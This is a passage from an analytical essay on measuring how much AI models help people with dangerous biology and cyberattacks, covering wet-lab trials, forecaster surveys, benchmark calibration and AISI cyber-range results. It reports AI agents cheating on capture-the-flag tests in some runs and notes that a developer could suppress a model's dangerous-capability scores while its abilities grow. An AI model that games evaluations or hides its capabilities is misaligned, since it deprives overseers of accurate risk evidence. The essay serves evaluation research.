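Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials. It also simplified the cloning and let people attempt the tasks separately, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. These conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker, so the 5% to 7% of participants who completed the core tasks did not show that they could build a dangerous virus. The effect on uplift is less clear, because uplift is the difference between the groups. If models are good at helping people find suppliers or set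 up a laboratory, the trial did not measure that help.

Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had at most 156 hours, could not study at home, and could not ask anyone for advice. A determined attacker could spend a year on the work and seek advice from strangers under a pretext. Such advice might replace some of what a model provides, so the ban on it may have made the models look more useful than they would be in practice. The short deadline could have distorted the result in either direction.

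The choice of novices limits the conclusions more than any of these conditions. A trained biologist may need help with only one or two steps, and might gain more from a model than a beginner would. Earlier experience did not predict which participants succeeded at growing cells, but they had too little of it for this to show how trained biologists would do. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial who works at the evaluation organisation METR, writes in a METR post (2026) that the trial directly addressed only one threat model, and that trials with teams of experts would be substantially harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new.

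The models also changed quickly. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Righetti counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. By the time the results appeared, many users had already replaced the tools it tested. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

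Righetti concludes that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks, but that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. The finding of lower risk is well supported for mid-2025, but the uncertainty about such trials is a reason not to treat this one's result as the true value when judging other tests.

### The Los Alamos pilot

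A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had addressed a similar question with an older model, OpenAI's o1. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, which took about three days. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it.

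Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. The gap narrowed when people who had failed could try again, to four of five with the model and three of five without. A final chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. Experts gave brief advice to anyone who was stuck, so the results of the second attempts partly reflect the experts' help.

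The observers' findings are the more useful part of the pilot. In an early version, volunteers used a model with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The observers no longer saw this problem with o1, but its answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed people down. A count of successes and failures would not have shown either problem, and both suggest where a better interface could increase uplift without any change in the model's knowledge of biology.

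The Los Alamos team also recommends choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a task that most of the comparison group completes leaves little room for improvement. But in Active Site's trial, so few people completed the core tasks that moderate effects were hard to detect. A very hard task therefore suits a small trial only when the expected effect is large.

A second recommendation, from the Los Alamos team, is to split a project into independent segments, so that a person who fails one can still attempt the next. This would have helped Active Site, because people in its trial who could not keep cells alive never got to attempt the virus step, and the trial produced no data on how much a model would have helped them there.

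### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before anyone knew them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey, which included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

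The virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of a 30% success rate without models and 40% with them. The superforecasters came closest, but they still expected models to double the success rate, from 8% to 16%. Specialists may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

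That is a small change for a result that surprised most of them, but it is defensible, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the question was about 2028. The disagreement among forecasters was also far larger than the change. In the first survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so the narrowing can't be attributed to the trial alone.

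The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions are one of the few attempts to connect the results of an uplift trial to an estimate of risk. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. Fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the estimated risk. This is plausible, since laboratory skill is one obstacle among several and the definition of an outbreak includes accidents in which no novice was involved. But the estimate is a median of opinions, and no data exist to check it against.

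The forecasters may also have overcorrected. After seeing the results, their median forecast for the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%, but this close agreement doesn't make them precise, because chance alone would typically move the result of an identical repeat, with the same models, by two or three points. Parry and colleagues point out that progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations.

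### What practitioners see as the weak points

Some of the trial's limitations apply to uplift trials in general. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such trials, in fields from biology to law. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, while Active Site's participants were still working, and two members of the interview team also worked on that trial. Only one of the 16 came from an AI company, so the paper mostly reflects how researchers outside these companies see the problems.

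Several interviewees worried that it is unclear what a trial tests if the model changes partway through. One, who was preparing a computer-security study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result describes a mixture of models. This applies to Active Site's trial, where the new releases were at least announced and the whole model group got access to them on the same day.

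One interviewee also expected more cheating than in drug trials. Active Site largely removed that risk by supplying laptops and blocking sites. But researchers can't hide from participants whether they have an AI model, so participants' expectations may affect how hard they work or how much they trust the model.

Trial results can also be misread. Researchers have to pick one route to a harmful outcome to keep a study manageable, and finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others. One interviewee complained that people often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they will use a model over the years after its release. Trials measure the first, but safety decisions often depend on the second. Another interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice.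 Participants in Active Site's trial had four hours of training, which is closer to the first case.

This difference matters most for models with published weights, since nobody can take the weights back. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, but only for releases that developers can at least partly reverse.

Paskov and colleagues recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. For laboratory work by novices, there are only two public trials of substantial length, one with ten people. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial, but as of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a follow-up with 2026 models. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

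A simple repeat would also be hard to interpret. If more people succeeded with the 2026 models, the reason could be better models or participants' extra year of experience with AI. A third group using the 2025 models would separate these explanations, if the developers still offered those models. Righetti notes that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward, although a third group would need more participants. The repeat should be larger in any case, because with 77 people in each group it could again fail to detect a doubling.

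## Calibrating cheap tests against laboratory trials

Active Site's eight-week trial took a team of four more than a year of work. Evaluators can run a benchmark on every new model before release, but they don't know how closely its scores track what people achieve in a laboratory. The main proposal is to run a few trials, find which benchmark scores rise and fall with the measured uplift, and use those benchmarks to estimate uplift for each new model.

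### An evidence hierarchy and "correlates of uplift"

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers. The lowest is theoretical arguments, which include surveys of forecasters and lessons from failed weapons programmes. The second is "evals", which range from multiple-choice exams to experts questioning a model over many turns. The third is real-world uplift trials, and the highest is actual attacks or near misses involving AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed without AI, so even after an attack, investigators would struggle to prove that the model made the difference.

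The post compares evals to in vitro studies, the tests on cells that drug developers run before they try a drug on people. It concedes most of the usual criticisms, including that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood". It also concedes that scores tend to climb smoothly, while usefulness can jump once a model passes some threshold, as happened with coding agents. This mismatch makes calibration especially difficult, and nobody knows where such a threshold might lie in biology.

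Laboratory trials can mislead too. SecureBio regards experiments with about ten people as hardly better than anecdotes, and considers only Active Site's trial large enough so far. A trial with the wrong participants, tasks or duration may find no effect because its design could not have detected the risk. Even a good trial may not persuade an official who worries about trained biologists if all the participants were novices.

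SecureBio proposes linking the tiers with a "correlate of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where a correlate of protection is an easily measured immune response, such as an antibody level, used to estimate whether a vaccine will protect people. To find a correlate of uplift, researchers would keep detailed records of how trial participants used their models. If one model helped people avoid a common mistake and another didn't, the researchers would check whether the two models also score differently on a benchmark task about the same method, and whether the overall gap in uplift matches the gap in scores. If no existing benchmark covered the mistake, they could write one.

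Vaccine researchers trust a correlate of protection after they have compared it with infections in people, usually across several studies. There is much less evidence for calibrating cheap tests of dangerous capabilities, because only one large trial has tested novices in a laboratory.

### Trials every six months

Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deploying it, which is too little time to run a trial for every release. In his METR post, Righetti proposes a separate programme of trials, about one every six months, with several models in each. The results would validate the benchmarks that companies run on each model between trials. He suggests that if officials ever needed constant evidence, a trial could run continuously and recruit new participants as new models appeared.

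A laboratory trial costs less than many people assume. Righetti gives $1.9 million for Active Site's trial, an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. SecureBio puts the cost of developing a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, which fits VCT but not LAB-Bench, which cost about 50% more than the trial. Benchmarks save money mainly when they are reused, since running an existing one on another model costs a small fraction of what it cost to build. Righetti thinks this advantage is smaller than it looks, because much of a benchmark's value used to come from showing that models were worse than experts, and models now overtake the experts within months.

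Two trials a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. He suggests that AI companies could share the cost or government institutes could pay it. The cost would probably be higher, because a trial the size of Active Site's is too small to detect even a doubling of a low success rate.

The plan leaves a period of uncertainty after each release. This may be tolerable while the developer still controls the model, because the developer can tighten safeguards if the next trial reveals a problem. But the safeguards have to exist by then. Righetti notes that the current filters for chemical and biological content probably took teams of engineers months to build, and he wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. A roughly calibrated benchmark would be good enough for deciding when to start, since a false alarm would only mean starting too soon.

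A reader's comment under SecureBio's post points out that a finding of no uplift becomes outdated much sooner than a finding of uplift. If a trial finds that one model gives dangerous help, its more capable successor presumably does too, and the open question becomes whether the safeguards work. Calibration is therefore most needed after a null result, but that is also when there is least to calibrate against, because a trial in which no model helped anyone can't show which benchmark would have identified a model that did.

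### A recount of the cloning failures

Even when a trial finds no uplift, its records can show why the models didn't help. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis of the cloning task in Active Site's trial. The trial's planners had expected models to help most with this task. The reanalysis used the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

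Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. Both choices depend on reading sequences and require no physical skill, so a model could in principle have made them. Of the 77 participants with access to models, 60 requested materials, and the trial's original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (about 21%) went on to make the correct products. On those figures, laboratory skill looks like the main obstacle.

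But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded each person's choice as the pieces used in their last attempt, according to the notebook. By this measure, 33 people had used the right pieces, and 29 of those had also used a method that could work. The success rate at the bench could thus be as high as 41% (12 of 29).

| Furthest point reached by the 77 people with models | Original coding | Recount |
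|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | not counted separately | 4 |
| Failed later, apparently at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The recount attributes 27 failures to planning rather than bench work. This fits what Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The recount also weakens the argument that the trial showed tacit knowledge to be a barrier that better models can't lower.

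The 41% is an upper estimate, as Rodriguez and colleagues' wording implies. People who found the right pieces despite poor advice were probably more careful than the rest, and may also have been better at bench work. With only 29 people, chance alone could put the true figure between about 26% and 59%. Coding by the last attempt could also misclassify some failures. Someone who chose the right pieces, failed at assembly and then switched to the wrong pieces would be recorded as having made a planning error, although the original problem was at the bench.

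Under the generous assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had received perfect advice and 41% of them had then succeeded, the model group's success rate at cloning would have been about 32%, double the observed 16% and well above the internet group's 18%. The virus task would have limited the effect on the whole sequence, because only 14 people with models completed it. If cloning had stopped none of those 14 and nothing else had changed, correcting this one kind of mistake would have raised the share of the model group finishing the core tasks to 18%, almost three times the internet group's 6.6%.

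This calculation describes a hypothetical trial, and it favours the models because it leaves the internet group's mistakes uncorrected. A fair estimate of the models' contribution would need the same recount for the internet group, some of whom presumably chose the wrong pieces too. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this part of the task because they expected models to be good at it and could easily check the answer. The balance between errors from bad advice and errors from poor technique may be quite different for keeping cells alive.

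The recount is also evidence against one obvious candidate for a correlate, scores on cloning problems. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's models partly for their scores on a benchmark of such problems, and Justen had found several models at or above expert level on LAB-Bench's version by spring 2025. Yet nearly half of the people who requested materials used the wrong pieces. As with VCT, the most likely reason is that experts had written the benchmark's problems, while the novices had to describe their own.

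### Newer models and old conversations

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared mid-2025 models with models from 2026. They found that the newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered in the trial and handled poorly written prompts much better. They conclude that future trials could find greater uplift. The second finding may matter more, because better handling of vague questions would especially help novices, and a benchmark written by experts would miss most of the improvement.

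Evaluators could turn this into a routine test by giving each new model the messages that participants wrote in old conversations and checking its answers. The messages are realistic, and evaluators don't have to recruit new novices. But only the first reply in each conversation is a fair test, because the participant's later messages respond to advice that the new model never gave. A newer model might also ask for a missing detail, which nobody can supply.

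A replay also can't show whether participants would have believed a correct answer, since many had access to several models at once and could have received contradictory advice. It can't show whether they would have carried out the advice either, so the best available figure for the bench work is an upper estimate from 29 people.

Choosing which conversations to replay creates a subtler bias. If researchers select only the places where older models went wrong, newer models can only do as well or better there. The newer models might make mistakes where the older ones were right, and the test would miss them. A fair replay would include a random sample of conversations, with the answers graded by people who don't know which model wrote them.

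### When a stand-in measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Medical researchers have long experience with stand-in measures, which they call surrogate endpoints. Measuring blood pressure takes minutes, while waiting to see who has a stroke takes years. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if testing whether the treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid way to test whether it changes the outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Prentice's criteria are:

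1. Z affects S.
2. Z affects T.
3. S predicts T.
4. Once S is known, Z provides no further information about T, so P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion requires the whole effect of the treatment to show up in the surrogate. If the treatment also affects the outcome by some other route, the surrogate can improve while patients get worse.

That happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a US trial that began in the 1980s. Heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. CAST first gave patients the drugs, kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed, and then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died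 (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The extra beats did predict death, as the third criterion requires, but the drugs also harmed the heart in a way that counting those beats did not detect.

The closest parallel for an AI benchmark is a developer who directly lowers a model's score. A benchmark may track uplift well among ordinary models but stop doing so once a company trains a model to score low on it. SecureBio notes that a firm could suppress performance on a dangerous-capability test while the underlying abilities continued to grow. Unlearning creates the same risk even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it can lower a multiple-choice score while leaving some of the knowledge recoverable.

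Active Site's trial can't validate any surrogate by Prentice's criteria. The second criterion requires the treatment to affect the true outcome, but the trial found no significant effect of model access on completion of the core tasks. The fourth requires the surrogate to account for the treatment's full effect on that outcome. Drug researchers can test this by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Benchmark scores don't allow that comparison, because everyone who uses a model shares its score and the people in the internet group have no score.

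Researchers could apply the criteria more directly to something they measure in each participant, such as whether they start lab work with a workable plan. The reanalysis did this for the model group. With the same information for the internet group, researchers could check whether people with equally good plans succeeded equally often, with or without a model. If they did, most of a model's help with cloning would come through better plans, and having novices write plans might be enough to measure it. If people with models still did better, the models must also have helped in some other way, perhaps by correcting technique.

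### Fitting uplift to scores

Medical statisticians have another method that suits benchmarks better. They collect many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. For AI, each model takes the place of a trial:

U_j = α + βS_j + ε_j

Here U_j is the uplift people get from model j, and S_j is the model's benchmark score. The slope β is the extra uplift associated with each additional point, α is the predicted uplift at a score of zero, and ε_j is the part of model j's uplift that the line doesn't predict. This is the one-benchmark version of the equation Vaccaro and colleagues proposed. A benchmark is a useful correlate of uplift only if β is clearly above zero and the errors are small.

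The following numbers are invented. Suppose a trial randomly assigns novices to one of four models or to the internet alone, and 5% of the internet group succeeds.

| Model (invented) | Benchmark score | Success rate | Uplift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% | 1 |
| B | 35% | 9% | 4 |
| C | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| D | 65% | 15% | 10 |

The best-fitting line for uplift (U) against test score (S) is U = −2.9 + 0.187 × S, which accounts for 93% of the variation in uplift. For a new model that scores 80%, the line predicts an uplift of 12 points. The 95% prediction interval is wide, from 4 to 20 points, because the line is fitted to only four models and the new model's score lies outside their range.

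Evaluators would normally have to forecast outside the range of past trials, because they most need forecasts for models stronger than any in those trials. o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, scored 43.8% on VCT. By 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. A straight line fitted to older models would also miss any sudden jump in usefulness of the kind SecureBio describes.

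Suppose the same invented trial had instead used a single AI group whose members could use any of the four models as they liked. If they used each equally and the results averaged out, the trial would report one uplift of 5 points and one average score of 42.5%. Any line through that single point fits perfectly. A slope of zero, which would mean the benchmark is irrelevant, predicts an uplift of 5 points for the new model. A slope of 0.187 predicts 12 points, and a slope of 0.4 predicts 20. The trial provides one equation with two unknowns, α and β, so recruiting more people would locate the point more precisely but wouldn't show which line is right.

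Active Site's trial had this design, since participants could switch freely between models or use several at once. Their total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The trial therefore gives a single estimate of the effect of access to all the models. Sorting participants afterwards by the model they used most would not isolate each model's effect, because they chose the models themselves. Someone who was failing might try one model after another, which would make the last one look worse than it was.

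An analyst could produce a forecast by assuming that a model with a score of zero gives no uplift, but the slope would then come largely from that assumption. In the invented example, this method gives a slope of 0.118 and a forecast of 9.4 points. The assumption is wrong even for this example, where the fitted line doesn't reach positive uplift until a score of about 16%.

Letting participants choose between models was reasonable for testing whether novices do better with the AI tools available to them, since real users also switch between models. But we can't use this design to answer the question about benchmarks.

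### How many people and how many models

Separating the models gives more than a single point, but the estimated slope is still very noisy. In the invented trial, with 75 people using each model, the slope of 0.187 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.39. So even a trial of 300 people, divided among four models that really differed, might fail to show that the benchmark tracks uplift at all. To have a 90% chance of detecting that slope, the trial would need about 245 people per model, or nearly a thousand in all.

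Researchers could instead fit the line to earlier steps, where success rates were closer to 50% and Active Site found differences easier to detect. That would require fewer participants. But finishing an early step is also a stand-in for finishing the project, so evaluators would have to validate both that the cheap test predicts success on the early step and that success on the early step predicts finishing the project.

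When there are many benchmarks and few models, a benchmark can also match measured uplift by chance. If researchers compare 20 benchmarks that are unrelated to uplift and independent of one another, there is a 57% chance that at least one ranks four models in exactly the same order as their measured uplift. Real benchmarks are far from independent, and Righetti notes that many scores appear highly correlated even across different subjects. If uplift rises over time as scores do, nearly any benchmark will seem to track it. A simple check is whether the benchmark predicts uplift better than the model's release date does.

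A benchmark that only measures general progress could still give good forecasts while models keep improving in the usual pattern. It would fail for an unusual model, such as one trained without hazardous biology papers or one specialised in biology, and developers would particularly want a good forecast for such models. A trial that included them would be a much harder test of the benchmark than one that compared successive flagship models.

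Benchmarks also saturate, so SecureBio runs some models on both the old benchmark and its replacement to keep the record of progress continuous. This works for tracking scores, but each changeover adds error to forecasts of uplift, because the new benchmark's link to real success would rest on its agreement with the old one until another trial could check that link directly.

### Trials that assign people to different models

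A small pilot outside biology has already randomly assigned participants to different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR presents this as a pilot of the method, and two models are too few to establish a line because a line fits any two points exactly.

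When all the models in a trial share one comparison group, that group's success rate is subtracted from every model's result, which shifts the whole line up or down but leaves its slope, β, unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate β without anyone working unaided, which helps because unaided participants are becoming harder to find. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more and more software developers declined to join a METR trial because they did not want to work without AI. They think this probably made their estimate of the speed-up too low.

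Without an unaided group, though, a trial measures only how much better one model is than another. It can't show whether both are harmless or both are dangerous, because α remains unknown. As a compromise, researchers could include a small internet-only group in some trials and the same older model in all of them, to help tell whether results improved because the models were better or because the users were more experienced.

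Researchers could build the benchmark from the recorded questions that novices asked in one trial, including the vague ones, and score new models on whether their advice would have led to a workable plan. Before the next trial, they could use those scores to publish a forecast of each model's uplift. The trial would then test the benchmark on people and models that had played no part in its design. An accurate forecast would be much stronger evidence for the benchmark than a good fit to results the researchers already had.

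Evaluators who use such a forecast to clear a model should look at the top of its range, because SecureBio is right that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than a false alarm. In the invented example, suppose a company had decided to add safeguards at 15 points of uplift. The central forecast of 12 is below that threshold, but the interval extends to 20, so the company would have to add the safeguards or run another trial to try to rule out uplift of 15 points or more.

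## Simulated network attacks and real intrusions

Biologists have no public record of AI-assisted attacks to check a benchmark against. Computer security researchers are better placed because they can attack a copy of a real program, or a whole simulated company, without hurting anyone, and a computer can check whether the attack worked. Real intrusions also leave traces for investigators to study, so evaluators can compare both standards with real events, although they can learn less from these events than one might hope.

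### From known flaws to unknown ones

One common test asks AI agents to reproduce software flaws that maintainers have already repaired. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) uses 1,507 such flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives a short description of the flaw and the program's code before the repair, and must write an input that crashes the program. The input counts only if it crashes the old version and leaves the repaired one running, so nobody has to judge the answer. Earlier research cited in the paper found that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

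The best CyberGym result in 2025 was 22.0%, from GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Models specially trained for ordinary programming scored 2% or less, despite strong results on a standard programming benchmark. This suggests that CyberGym measures something more specific than coding skill, although those models were also fairly small.

A test built from known flaws may measure memory. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that a model that exploits a flaw it saw in training, or can look up, shows only that it can use an existing discovery. Cutting off the internet prevents lookups but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have access. Wang and colleagues compared how often four models reproduced flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended, and found no significant difference. However, the samples of later flaws were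 small. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones (8 of 142), a gap that could reflect either memory or chance.

Finding unknown flaws is a better check, and the agents first did this by accident. Some of the inputs they wrote also crashed the repaired programs, and 35 still crashed the latest versions. Wang and colleagues traced these 35 to nine unknown flaws, which had been in the software for at least 969 days on average. The team then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the current versions of 431 projects for more. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common, which brought the total to 34. Maintainers had repaired ten of them by the time the paper appeared.

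These repairs are the kind of evidence the performance standard requires, because a maintainer who changes the code has independently confirmed that the flaw was real. Google's automated testing service already covered all of these projects, so the agents found flaws it had missed. Nobody gave human experts the same budget for comparison.

Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Their evidence is that, of two models, the one with the higher CyberGym score also found more unknown flaws. An irrelevant benchmark would produce that result half the time. A stronger test would be to use CyberGym scores to forecast how many unknown flaws each of several new models will find, then count the flaws they find.

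The same approach has since produced much larger numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But the programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

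Curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, allows a rough comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI scanners. Its maintainers had reportedly used several of those scanners already, and Mythos Preview then found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This is only one project, but the result supports Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, is unclear.

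Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill from triggering a crash, because a crash alone does not give an attacker control. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests exploitation with 898 cases from real software. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) extends CyberGym towards defence by asking agents to find, demonstrate and repair 920 flaws. Both also give evaluators harder tasks, which they need because CyberGym is now essentially saturated, according to Epoch AI, about a year after its best score was 22%. *ExploitGym* estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws would let an attacker take control, so a model that scored 65% might have solved every solvable case.

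### A simulated company network

Breaking into a company takes many steps, and a benchmark of separate flaws doesn't test whether a model can link those steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, at first adapted "capture the flag" contests, in which competitors break into a small system to retrieve a hidden string. In a 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem explained that these contests were too simple and poorly represented defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

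One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first surveying the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, far more than most benchmarks allow. AISI found that models were still making progress when the budget ran out, so a large budget matters for ruling out danger.

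AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 3 of 10.

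With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and if two models were equally good, the newer one would still get at least three more successes than the older one about one time in eight. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so anyone who relies on such a result needs to know exactly which one AISI tested.

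The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones by the summer. Models that anyone can download trailed the leaders by about seven months on this range. That lag matters for a threat model because developers can't suspend a criminal's access to a downloaded model.

In the simulation behind AISI's April result, the attacker already had access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive tools. A model was also not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

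The absence of defenders changes what a 30% success rate means. If failure has no consequences, an attacker can keep trying, and five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. If each failed attempt instead has a 50% chance of alerting a security team that shuts the attacker out permanently, the overall chance of success can't exceed about 46%, however many attempts the attacker plans. Defenders would presumably also lower the 30% success rate itself. Retries are cheap in the simulation. A run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and much less with some open models, according to The Decoder.

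Agents sometimes break the rules of these tests, and it isn't obvious how to score those runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, depending on the model. An unexpected way through the target may be a real sign of skill, since real attackers don't follow an intended route. But a shortcut that exists only because of how the evaluators set up the test gives no evidence about how the agent would perform in an attack on a company.

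### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then spent five months building a range with defences, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The earlier ranges contained a sequence of weaknesses for the model to find. AISI did not deliberately build a way into Zero Energy, and it gave the models only an objective.

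AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, it announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the "Critical" level of its cyber risk scale, succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The experts who built the test underestimated the models, unlike the forecasters for Active Site's laboratory trial, who had expected too much.

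Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is still high.

The result rules out one explanation for the earlier successes, that models were only good at finding routes a designer had left for them. It also partly answers the complaint about missing defences, since automated protection was running on the machines. But no security team was watching, and the network had no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and a standard Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.

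An error in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI treats this as "assumed compromise" and plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately. For now, Zero Energy shows what the models can do when they start with partial access to the network.

The simulation may also have been harder than some real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. A company with old, unmonitored systems is probably in more danger than the simulated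 one was, while a company with a good security team may be in much less.

Tests on real products show a similar but less complete improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's FrontierCyber test, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
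| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better as the labelled difficulty rose, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones. Some of this may be noise, but the labels may also not match what is difficult for a model. If so, the empty bottom row is less reassuring than it looks. The 20-hour estimate for The Last Ones has the same weakness. AISI calls human completion time an inexact predictor of model performance, because models fail at some quick tasks and easily complete some long ones.

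### People with and without a model

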